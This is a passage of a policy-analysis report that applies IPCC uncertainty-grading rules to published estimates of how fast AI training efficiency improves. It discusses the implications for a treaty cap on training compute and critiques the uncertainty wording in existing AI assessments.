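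### Printing the number and naming the quantity

The best-supported fix is to print the probability range in the same sentence as the term. This helped readers with the IPCC, US intelligence and NATO scales. Budescu found that it also brought readings in different languages closer together, which matters for a treaty with official versions in several languages. A definitions clause would help less if delegates consult it as rarely as the participants opened their tables. Drafters should print both ends of the range, because in an experiment cited by Wintle and colleagues, people's interpretations drifted less toward 50% when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw ">66%".

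The range can also be narrower than the official one when the evidence allows. Budescu suggests letting authors write, for example, "likely (65–75%)". In the first US study, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, and 39% of these lay wholly within the IPCC's official limits, compared with 22% for people who saw the full official range.

The binding articles of a treaty could use numbers alone. Mandel and Irwin found no benefit from adding words to the numbers, and they cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk more when they read "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number. Words may still be useful in a summary for readers who prefer them.

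A printed probability is of little use if readers don't know what it refers to. In an example from Budescu and colleagues, people may agree on the probability of a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current but not on what counts as large or abrupt. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) points to an IPCC sentence stating that the thresholds for climate tipping points are uncertain and that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The sentence ends with "medium confidence", and readers cannot tell which claim that rating covers.

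"Algorithmic progress is likely to remain rapid" would have both faults. A usable version might be: "From 2026 to 2028, the training compute needed to match model M on test T very likely (90–100%) fell by at least half each year." The figures are invented, but the sentence gives the quantity, the period and the probability, and a regulator could put the rate into the formula for a revised cap.

IPCC confidence levels have no official numeric equivalents. Given how IPCC authors read "likely" with "medium confidence", it is safer to give the confidence level in a separate sentence that says exactly which claim it covers. The text should also say how the panel calculated any probability. Dethier argues that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim under a particular method, so two 90% figures from different methods may not mean the same thing.

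## What has been measured about algorithmic efficiency

Researchers cannot observe the efficiency rate g directly. They see models improve, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery do not explain. Because g is a remainder, any error in measuring compute or capability carries over into g.

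Most estimates require each model's training compute (often secret), capability and release date. Capability scores come from standard tests called benchmarks. New models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within a year or two, so long records are rare. Anson Ho, a co-author of several estimates, describes these problems in a February 2026 review for the research institute Epoch AI. The error bars on the estimates Ho collected span efficiency improvements by a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year.

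### Statistical models of past systems

The historical starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures how well each one predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law in which the prediction error L depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

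L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a 2023 model performs like an older model with more parameters and more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to that of effective compute. If each of them doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months (invented figures).

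Their actual result was also 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which converts to an annual rate of g = 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3). It covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, the later work that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their statistical model by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. In the version they chose, better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. But some versions in which the exponents α and β could vary did nearly as well, so they could not rule out that the savings depend on the size of the run.

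The Epoch AI review lists the same study with a central estimate of 3 and a wider 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, after a recalculation with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6, which matches the original interval. A government relying on that range would plan for an upper bound about a tenth of the recalculated one.

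*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around short-lived benchmarks by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It then relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used families of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same recipe. They found k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by this factor:

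g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The central estimate is 4 with the LLaMA 2 family, 5 with the original LLaMA and 20 with LLaMA 3.1, and the three 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50. The LLaMA 3.1 estimate is high because its k is low, which means that extra compute adds little capability and better algorithms and data have to explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that family but had no strong reason to exclude it.

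*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability. The evaluation organisation METR tracks how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this trend that g is about 3.5. The 95% interval, converted from a later paper that uses their estimate, is roughly 2 to 37.

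Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, though they call this assumption contestable. If it holds and compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. A treaty that slowed the growth of compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, and past values of g would be too high for the years after the treaty took effect.

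Statistical models also can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of its users' skill. Ho admits that one of the earlier papers treated software as equally good at every lab on a given date, which is clearly false. If the labs with the most compute also have unusually good or bad algorithms, the calculation mixes the two effects. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate. In the Epoch AI review, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

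### Lines through the cheapest models

A simpler method needs no scaling law. Researchers pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through those models over time. The slope gives g.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, estimated the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency in December 2025, using models released since 2023. The median trend across capability levels was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the same trends gives about 60, the top of the range that Barnett cites. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

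Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope sharply. At one capability level, Scher's data imply a 30,000-fold gain per year. In a more extreme case from the Epoch AI review, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The gap is most likely because the two companies used very different amounts of compute to train similar models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast efficiency improved. Taking the median across capability levels limits the influence of such cases, but each line still depends on only a few models.

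Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates estimates of efficiency. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Counted this way, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, an apparent saving of more than thirtyfold. Under a compute cap, developers could still distil from existing models, but they could not lawfully train a larger one to distil from.

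Ho also compares two individual models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, which implies a g of 2 to 5. This result supports the more moderate estimates, though a single pair of models cannot establish a trend.

### Retraining old and new designs

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by training old and new designs under the same conditions and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same performance. These experiments are expensive, so the published ones have been tiny compared with commercial models.

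Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the historical gains came from. They took the 2024 estimate by Ho's team to mean that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They built a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped in older components one at a time. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network stable each improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Newer schedules for how fast the model learns made less than 5% difference.

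The tested components together accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Untested innovations contributed less than another factor of ten, according to an estimate based on other published studies. The combined gain is therefore below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

They also found that multiplying individual improvements overstates their combined effect. When they reverted four components separately, the efficiency losses multiplied to a factor of 3.43, but reverting all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Old components apparently work better with each other than inside a modern design. Combining the gains that inventors report would make the error worse, because Gundlach and colleagues found those gains to be much higher than later independent measurements.

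*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a newer experiment that varies the training data as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public model recipe and one public text dataset. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

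The newest recipe and data together improved efficiency over the 2019 pair by a factor of 1.57 a year, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation, or about 68%). That compounds to a factor of about 15 over six years, less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. The gains from the four components do not simply multiply either.

This is the narrowest interval in the literature, but it covers only the uncertainty from variation between training runs, not from the choice of recipes, text collections and benchmarks. Patel and Han expect their figure to miss gains that appear only in larger models or with longer texts. They also left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, and data that companies buy from human experts. Their 1.57 is therefore best read as the rate for public methods at a small scale.

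### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap between 100 and 22,000 by arguing that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger proportion of the compute in larger training runs. A small experiment would therefore miss most of their benefit.

The main example is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. A modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The other example is researchers' 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, which wasted more compute as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it.

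They then extended both gains to the amounts of compute that leading models used. For 2012 to 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, or about 2.23-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6 (6,930 / 2,700) covers everything that helps small and large runs equally, and amounts to only about 9% a year over the eleven years.

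By 2025, the total gain in algorithmic efficiency was a factor of 21,400. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 846, and correcting the balance between model size and training data accounted for a factor of nearly 10. Most of the measured progress came from these two changes, whose benefits grew with training compute, which was increasing about 4.2-fold a year for leading models.

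*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes an imaginary world in which developers adopt transformers in 2018 and never improve an algorithm again. As they scale up, transformers' advantage over LSTMs keeps growing, so the usual method would measure this growth as years of algorithmic progress.

The choice of baseline can determine whether any progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as compute grows, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero.

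### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The weak point is the extrapolation from small training runs to large ones. According to Epoch AI's review, the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of about 10^23 FLOP. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". A trend found in small runs may stop holding well below commercial scale.

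A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how sensitive the transformer's estimated advantage is to extrapolation. If the advantage follows a power law through the two measured points, 6.3 and 26, the exponent is about 0.42, and the advantage at 2 × 10^23 FLOP would be about 18,000. If the exponent fell to 0.30 beyond the measured range, the advantage would be about 2,900, more than four-fifths lower.

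Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. Their transformer results do agree with other groups' measurements. Earlier work on the main claim is mixed. A study of speech models also found that transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs, but several studies of other design changes found little effect.

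*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses much larger models to test whether the benefit of extra compute on a knowledge and reasoning benchmark changed between late 2022 and later periods. All the estimated changes were positive, as expected if progress depends on scale, but none was statistically significant. This is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, whose two scale-dependent changes date from 2017 and 2022, and who found that newer components help about equally at every scale they tested. If both results are right, scale-dependent gains explain much of the past progress but less of the progress from newer techniques.

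Ho observes that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale. Scale-dependence probably accounts for a substantial part of the historical estimates, but the 2.6 figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for small runs.

A treaty could also change which algorithms people look for. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to use them, so capabilities eventually stop rising after compute stops growing. They add that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might develop methods that work well in small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Past data come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they are weak evidence of what researchers would achieve after years under a cap.

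### Different quantities called algorithmic progress

Some of the disagreement among estimates arises because they measure different things. Byrnes compares three popular figures that seem to confirm each other: a halving time of about eight months from Ho's team, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei of a factor of about 4 a year, and an estimate from AI prices of a factor of about 3 a year. The halving time applies to training on public data. Amodei's guess may include faster use of the hardware, which does not reduce the FLOP count. The price figure applies to running models after training. The similarity of the three figures is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

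The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues excludes post-training. Most later estimates include some of the benefits of post-training, because they test finished models, but they rarely include its compute, which developers do not publish. This makes recent models appear to have needed less training compute than they did. The benefits can be large. One estimate in the Epoch AI review puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. These models also use more compute when they answer, which a cap on training compute would not count.

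Scher measured how quickly developers can match a known capability with less compute. These developers already know the capability is achievable, and they can distil from the model that reached it first. Developers trying to reach new capabilities with a given amount of compute have neither advantage, so progress at the frontier could be slower. A cap that holds models at a level they have already reached depends mainly on the rate of catching up, so the higher estimates deserve more weight in assessing such a cap than in forecasting the most advanced models.

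Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute does not explain. Patel and Han's experiment supports this argument at small scales. Byrnes agrees that data matter a great deal and guesses that, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, the core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

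The formula for a revised cap is the same whether the savings come from algorithms or data, but the source matters for predictions. Patel and Han point out that most of the text collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. They also suspect that careful selection helps small models more than large ones. But nobody has measured well how far synthetic data can extend the supply.

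*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training, fell by a factor of 3.22 a year for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The estimate is based on the prices of a small set of downloadable models between April 2024 and November 2025, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Unadjusted prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

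Developers can reduce the compute needed for inference by using more in training. They can train a small model for longer than would be efficient, so that it matches the performance of a larger model that takes more compute to run. Cutting inference compute by a factor of ten this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute, according to figures that Tadepalli cites. This raises inference efficiency but lowers training efficiency, and only training efficiency belongs in the formula for a cap.

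Training prices can also be a misleading measure of algorithmic progress. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better use of the chips for a factor of 2.5. That leaves a factor of 40 for algorithms and data, which means the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and presents the split as a plausibility check, but the result is close to Patel and Han's 1.57, which also concerns small models.

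### Combined estimates

Two researchers tried in 2026 to combine the evidence into one figure. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is a tenfold gain a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho treats this as a personal judgement that could easily change, and finds the compounded result strange. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, although their designs are not very different. Better data and scale-dependent gains might explain the discrepancy, but Ho is not sure that they are enough.

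In October 2026, Tadepalli estimated about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wanted to know whether AI could accelerate its own development, which depends more on the cost of running AI researchers than on the cost of training them. Tadepalli therefore gave the inference estimate half the weight and split the rest equally among the 2024 language-model study, the scale-independent remainder from Gundlach and colleagues, and a study of image recognition.

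The average uses the natural logarithms of the four rates: 1.17 for inference, 0.99 for language models, 0.09 for the scale-independent remainder and 0.92 for images. Their weighted average is 0.92, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 a year (e^0.92). Without the inference estimate, the average of the other three is 0.67, or a factor of about 1.9 a year. That is closer to the estimate needed for a cap on training compute, but it still includes image recognition and relies mostly on data from before 2024.

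Tadepalli's interval is also too narrow to cover all four of the estimates it combines. Its width is the average of the uncertainty within each study and ignores the differences between studies. One of the four estimates, the 0.09 from Gundlach and colleagues, falls outside the resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02.

The following table gives annual rates. The percentages differ, so the widths of the intervals are not directly comparable.

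| Source | What it measures | Central g | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Recalculation listed by Epoch AI | The same, with updated data | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 (lowest to highest end of three 95% intervals) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, length of tasks completed | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
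| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pre-training at the scale of leading models, 2012–2023, by extrapolation | 2.2 | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | The scale-independent part of the same gain | 1.09 | None |
| Scher (December 2025), listed by Epoch AI | Catching up, mostly pre-training | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho (February 2026), for Epoch AI | All training, personal judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
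| Patel and Han (2026) | Pre-training at 10^19 FLOP, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 (about 68%) |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Four studies combined, half the weight on inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

The low figures mostly come from small-scale pre-training or older systems, and the high ones from recent finished models that benefit from post-training, distillation and better data. A treaty's cap would apply to recent models, which is a reason to prefer the higher figures, but those figures depend most on judgement and uncertain compute estimates. Ho's conclusion that g is "several times per year" fits most of the evidence on commercial models. The evidence does not support choosing between 3 and 10 with any confidence.

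All these estimates describe models from 2025 or earlier. Tadepalli notes that AI companies now report that their own systems speed up their research. The rate may have changed since the data were collected.

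## Grading the efficiency estimates by IPCC rules

An IPCC author team would grade these estimates by writing a few short findings about g and rating each one. AI has no such team, and nobody has graded the estimates officially. This section applies the rules of Mastrandrea and colleagues as an illustration, and other people could reasonably choose different ratings.

Three claims matter for a compute cap: that the training compute needed for a fixed capability is falling (g is above 1), that it falls by more than a stated factor each year, and that it would keep falling at the same rate after a treaty capped training runs. Ratings apply to individual claims, not whole topics, so two claims based on the same studies can get different ratings. The table shows this with two versions of the claim about the size of g.

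| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Criterion | What authors may state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g is above 1 | Robust | High | B | Very high confidence, or a plain fact |
| g is above 2 | Medium | Medium | D | A likelihood, with medium confidence stated |
| g is above 3 | Medium | Low | D | Low confidence at most |
| The past rate would continue under a cap | Limited | Low | A | Evidence and agreement ratings only |

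### Evidence and agreement

The claim that g is above 1 has the best support. Researchers have fitted statistical models, drawn trend lines through the cheapest models and retrained old designs, and every central estimate is above 1. The retraining experiments matter most because the researchers set the compute themselves rather than guessing companies' secret figures. One doubt is that developers tune models to do well on tests, which exaggerates progress. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho thinks this should make people slightly more sceptical of fast progress. But such tuning would have to explain nearly all of the measured gain to bring g down to 1.

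Criterion B also requires authors to explain why they don't expect the opposite change. A developer can go back to an older method, so the least compute needed for a capability cannot rise unless people lose the method or access to the data.

The evidence for claims about the size of g is only medium. There are many studies, but most infer g from short records and estimated compute. Some of the most relevant figures also come from informal sources, including Ho's review, which appeared in a newsletter for opinionated takes, and Scher's blog post.

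Agreement depends on the threshold, since eight of the ten central estimates listed earlier are above 2 but only four are above 3. Experts do not quite agree on an order of magnitude, with central estimates for whole training recipes ranging from 1.57 to 20.

"Above 2" is an open-ended range, so it falls under criterion D. This report assigns it a likelihood with medium confidence, as IPCC authors have sometimes done despite criterion E.

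Nobody has observed AI research under a cap, so the claim that the past rate would continue under one has limited evidence and low agreement, and it meets only criterion A.

### From intervals to probabilities

Ho and Scher each published a best guess with an 80% interval. Ho's best guess is 10, with an interval of 2 to 50. Scher's is 20, with an interval of 2 to 200. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) presents Scher's estimate as an expectation for the following year.

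To get the probability of any other value, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of g follows a bell curve, fits both sets of numbers exactly. Ho's best guess is five times the lower end of the interval and a fifth of the upper end, and for Scher the factor is ten on both sides. An 80% interval leaves 10% on each side, and on a bell curve those points lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The standard deviations of ln g are therefore:

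Ho: ln(50/10) / 1.28 = 1.26

Scher: ln(200/20) / 1.28 = 1.80

For Ho, a g of 3 is ln(10/3) / 1.26 = 0.96 standard deviations below the centre, and 83% of a bell curve lies above that point. The same calculation for Scher gives 85%.

Tadepalli published a full distribution for the yearly rate r = ln g rather than for g. In it, ln r is normally distributed with mean ln 0.92 and standard deviation 0.40. For g to be above 3, r must be above ln 3 = 1.099. That threshold is ln(1.099/0.92) / 0.40 = 0.44 standard deviations above the mean, so the distribution gives a 33% probability that g is above 3.

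| Claim | Ho, for Epoch AI | Scher, for MIRI | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| g above 1.5 | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| g above 2 | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| g above 3 | 83% | 85% | 33% |
| g above 5 | 71% | 78% | 8% |
| g above 10 | 50% | 65% | 1% |

In IPCC terms, a g above 3 is "likely" according to Ho and Scher, but on the edge of "unlikely" according to Tadepalli. According to all three, a g above 2 is at least "likely" and a g above 1.5 is "very likely".

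The probabilities for the two lower thresholds also depend less on the assumed shape of the distribution. Ho's and Scher's intervals both start at 2, so for any shape, each implies a 90% chance that g exceeds 2 and at least a 90% chance that it exceeds 1.5. But 3 lies between the lower end and the best guess. If the best guess is the median, the chance that g exceeds 3 could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on the shape.

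A floor can still be useful when the sources disagree too much for any central value to be. The three medians are 10, 20 and about 2.5, so most of each distribution is above a floor of 2. The sources split on a threshold of 3, which is above one median and below the other two. But a floor leaves out a lot. Someone who knows only that g is probably above 2 cannot tell whether it is 3 or 30, and after two years the caps for those two values differ by a factor of 100.

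Authors could add a ceiling on g, since the IPCC's rules encourage them to describe the extremes. The chance that g is below 50 is 90% according to Ho, 69% according to Scher and almost 100% according to Tadepalli, so it is at least "likely" under all three estimates. Scher's estimate leaves a 31% chance that g is above 50, which would matter to a government that worries mainly about very fast progress.

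### Shared data and different quantities

The three distributions are not independent. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and Ho's review lists Scher's result among its evidence, so an error in those estimates would affect both. Scher weighed earlier studies too, including the 2024 study by Ho's team, which is also one of Tadepalli's four inputs. This overlap is another reason not to rate the evidence as robust.

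The sources also measure different things. Scher estimated the rate of catching up, Ho covered all training, and Tadepalli put half the weight on running models. All three could be right about their own quantity, and part of the apparent disagreement about g would then be about definitions. An author team would have to choose one definition before rating anything.

Only Tadepalli's distribution makes the threshold of 3 contentious. The table compares the published distribution with two recalculations from the same inputs to show how much it depends on the method.

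| Version of the distribution | g above 1.5 | g above 2 | g above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 98% | 76% | 33% |
| Mixture of the four estimates | 82% | 71% | 40% |
| Without the inference estimate | 92% | 46% | 8% |

Unlike the published version, a mixture reflects how far apart the four estimates are. Sampling from it means picking one estimate at random, according to its weight, and then drawing a rate from that estimate's distribution. The chance of a g above 1.5 drops to 82%, because one of the estimates covers only the scale-independent part of past progress, at about 9% a year, and almost none of its distribution reaches 1.5.

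The other recalculation drops the inference estimate and weights the remaining three equally. The chance that g is above 2 then falls below one half. But a third of the weight now goes to the scale-independent part, which leaves out most of the measured gain, and another third to image recognition. The 2024 language-model study alone gives 89%. Because choices like these move the probability between 46% and 89%, the claim deserves medium confidence at best, even though it rates as "likely" under all three published distributions.

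### The rate under a cap

All these figures describe years in which companies trained ever larger models and researchers could work on whatever they liked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A cap would stop that growth, and MIRI's draft treaty would also ban much of the research. The revised cap depends on what g would be after those changes, and nobody has measured g under those conditions.

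There are several reasons to expect a lower rate. Gains that depend on scale, such as transformers' growing advantage over older networks, would no longer add to g, because nobody would be scaling up and every developer would already have the best method available on the day of signing.

Researchers also need large runs to find out which ideas work. The Epoch AI review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods work only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been useless, and researchers under a low cap might never discover the next such method.

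However, a cap would give developers more reason to look for improvements that work only in small runs, which are of little use to a company planning a huge one. Improving training data may not require larger runs either. Ho expects limited compute to slow progress substantially but sees plenty of room for disagreement.

The number of researchers matters too. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in logarithms, and that each doubling of research input doubled efficiency about 1.07 times. If a treaty made AI research less profitable and staff growth halved to 0.43, the long-run efficiency rate in that model would fall to 1.07 × 0.43 = 0.46, or a g of about 1.6 instead of 2.5. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the past relationship would hold and leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, which a treaty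 might also restrict.

AI systems could instead speed up progress by doing the research themselves. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year if AI fully automated AI research. The log-normal curve fitted to Ho's interval gives such a year almost no chance, because the interval describes recent progress, without automated research. An author team would have to report that possibility as a separate finding, conditional on full automation.

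The IPCC advises grading the two parts of a conditional finding separately. Here, authors can assign a likelihood to the past rate of efficiency gains but not to its continuation under a cap. A single grade for both would wrongly imply that the evidence about the past supports the prediction.

### Three model findings and a bad one

The wording below shows how a panel might report the claims. A traceable account follows each finding.

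> From 2012 to 2025, the training compute that language models needed to reach a fixed score on standard tests fell (very high confidence).

Statistical models, trend lines and controlled retraining all show a decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The retraining experiments do not depend on secret company data. Tuning models to the tests may exaggerate the decline but is very unlikely to account for all of it. Developers can return to older methods, so there is no reason to expect the compute needed to increase.

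> From 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to match an existing language model's test scores likely (66–100%) fell by more than half per year on average. This counts only the compute used to train the new model, not any larger model it learned from. Confidence in this probability is medium.

Three published distributions give this claim probabilities of 90%, 90% and 76%. They share some data, and none covers exactly this period and quantity. Scher's is an expectation for 2026, and Tadepalli's puts half its weight on the cost of running models. Small-scale experiments with public methods found a fall of only about a third a year, but they left out synthetic data and data bought from human experts. Confidence is medium because a reasonable change to one of the distributions lowers the probability it gives the claim to 46%.

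A team that wanted a firmer finding could lower the floor to 1.5, which would mean that required compute falls by more than a third a year. The probability of that is at least 82% in every version of the calculation, so "likely" would be easier to defend with high confidence.

It is not known how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability would fall under a treaty cap (limited evidence, low agreement). It would fall more slowly than in 2023 to 2025 if past gains depended mostly on growing compute or on research that the treaty bans. It could fall as fast or faster if researchers turned to methods for small training runs, or if AI systems did much of the research.

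No country has capped training compute, so the evidence consists of economic models and long extrapolations from small experiments. Experts disagree about how much a shortage of compute would slow research. Under criterion A, authors therefore assign no confidence level and instead explain what would raise or lower the rate.

A careless panel might compress all of this into one sentence:

> Algorithmic efficiency is likely to continue improving by around 3× per year (medium confidence), so the cap should fall threefold each year.

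The sentence uses the wrong likelihood term, although 3 is the most familiar estimate. If "around 3" means 2.5 to 3.5, the probability is 7% according to Ho, 4% according to Scher and 28% according to Tadepalli. All of these are below 33%, so the correct term is "unlikely". The sentence also treats the past rate as a forecast for a world with a cap. Readers cannot tell whether "medium confidence" refers to the past rate or the forecast, or whether "efficiency" refers to training or running a model. The last clause is a recommendation, and an assessment should leave that decision to the parties.

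### Uncertainty language in existing AI assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI capabilities. In its section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, based on one 2024 study. They call such estimates highly uncertain and note that data are limited. But they give the range no likelihood term, confidence level or probability, so a reader can't tell whether the chance of a value outside it is 5% or 50%.

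The study measured progress from 2012 to 2023, but the summary at the top of the section presents the range of 2 to 6 as a projection. Under the IPCC's rules, the projection is a new finding and needs its own rating.

A traceable account might also have exposed a problem with the arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. At the upper bound of 6 times a year, the saving would be 216-fold after three years and about 1,300-fold after four. A saving of 10 to 100 times over four years implies progress of 1.8 to 3.2 times a year, which is in the lower part of their range. A regulator who relied on the sentence would badly underestimate the saving if progress were fast. The same section is also inconsistent about the growth of training compute by 2030,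 giving a 125-fold increase in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another, which match fivefold annual growth over three years and five years respectively.

For the overall path of AI, the writers use four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are described as "plausible", a word that is not on the IPCC's scale. It may be an honest choice when experts disagree this much, but governments can't use it to judge which scenarios are more likely.

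The United Nations now has its own body for this work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their first report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That consensus applies to the report as a whole, whereas IPCC authors rate agreement on each finding. In the executive summary, the members use words such as "likely" and "may" without giving probability ranges for them.

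That summary discusses a trend much like g. The members write that if the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. They don't say how probable it is that the doubling will continue. An IPCC team would try to rate both the trend and its continuation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still adopt graded terms. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, and on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* it promises briefs on fast-moving issues and another annual report for a UN meeting in May 2027. A brief on algorithmic efficiency would be a small first test of the IPCC's scales.

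Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the largest general AI research conference, run a process for building consensus directly among researchers. It would be modelled on the IPCC and start with pilot projects. The paper argues that many groups produce evidence about AI and a few summarise it, but none has a process for reaching scientific agreement. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so it could draw on far more researchers than an appointed panel.

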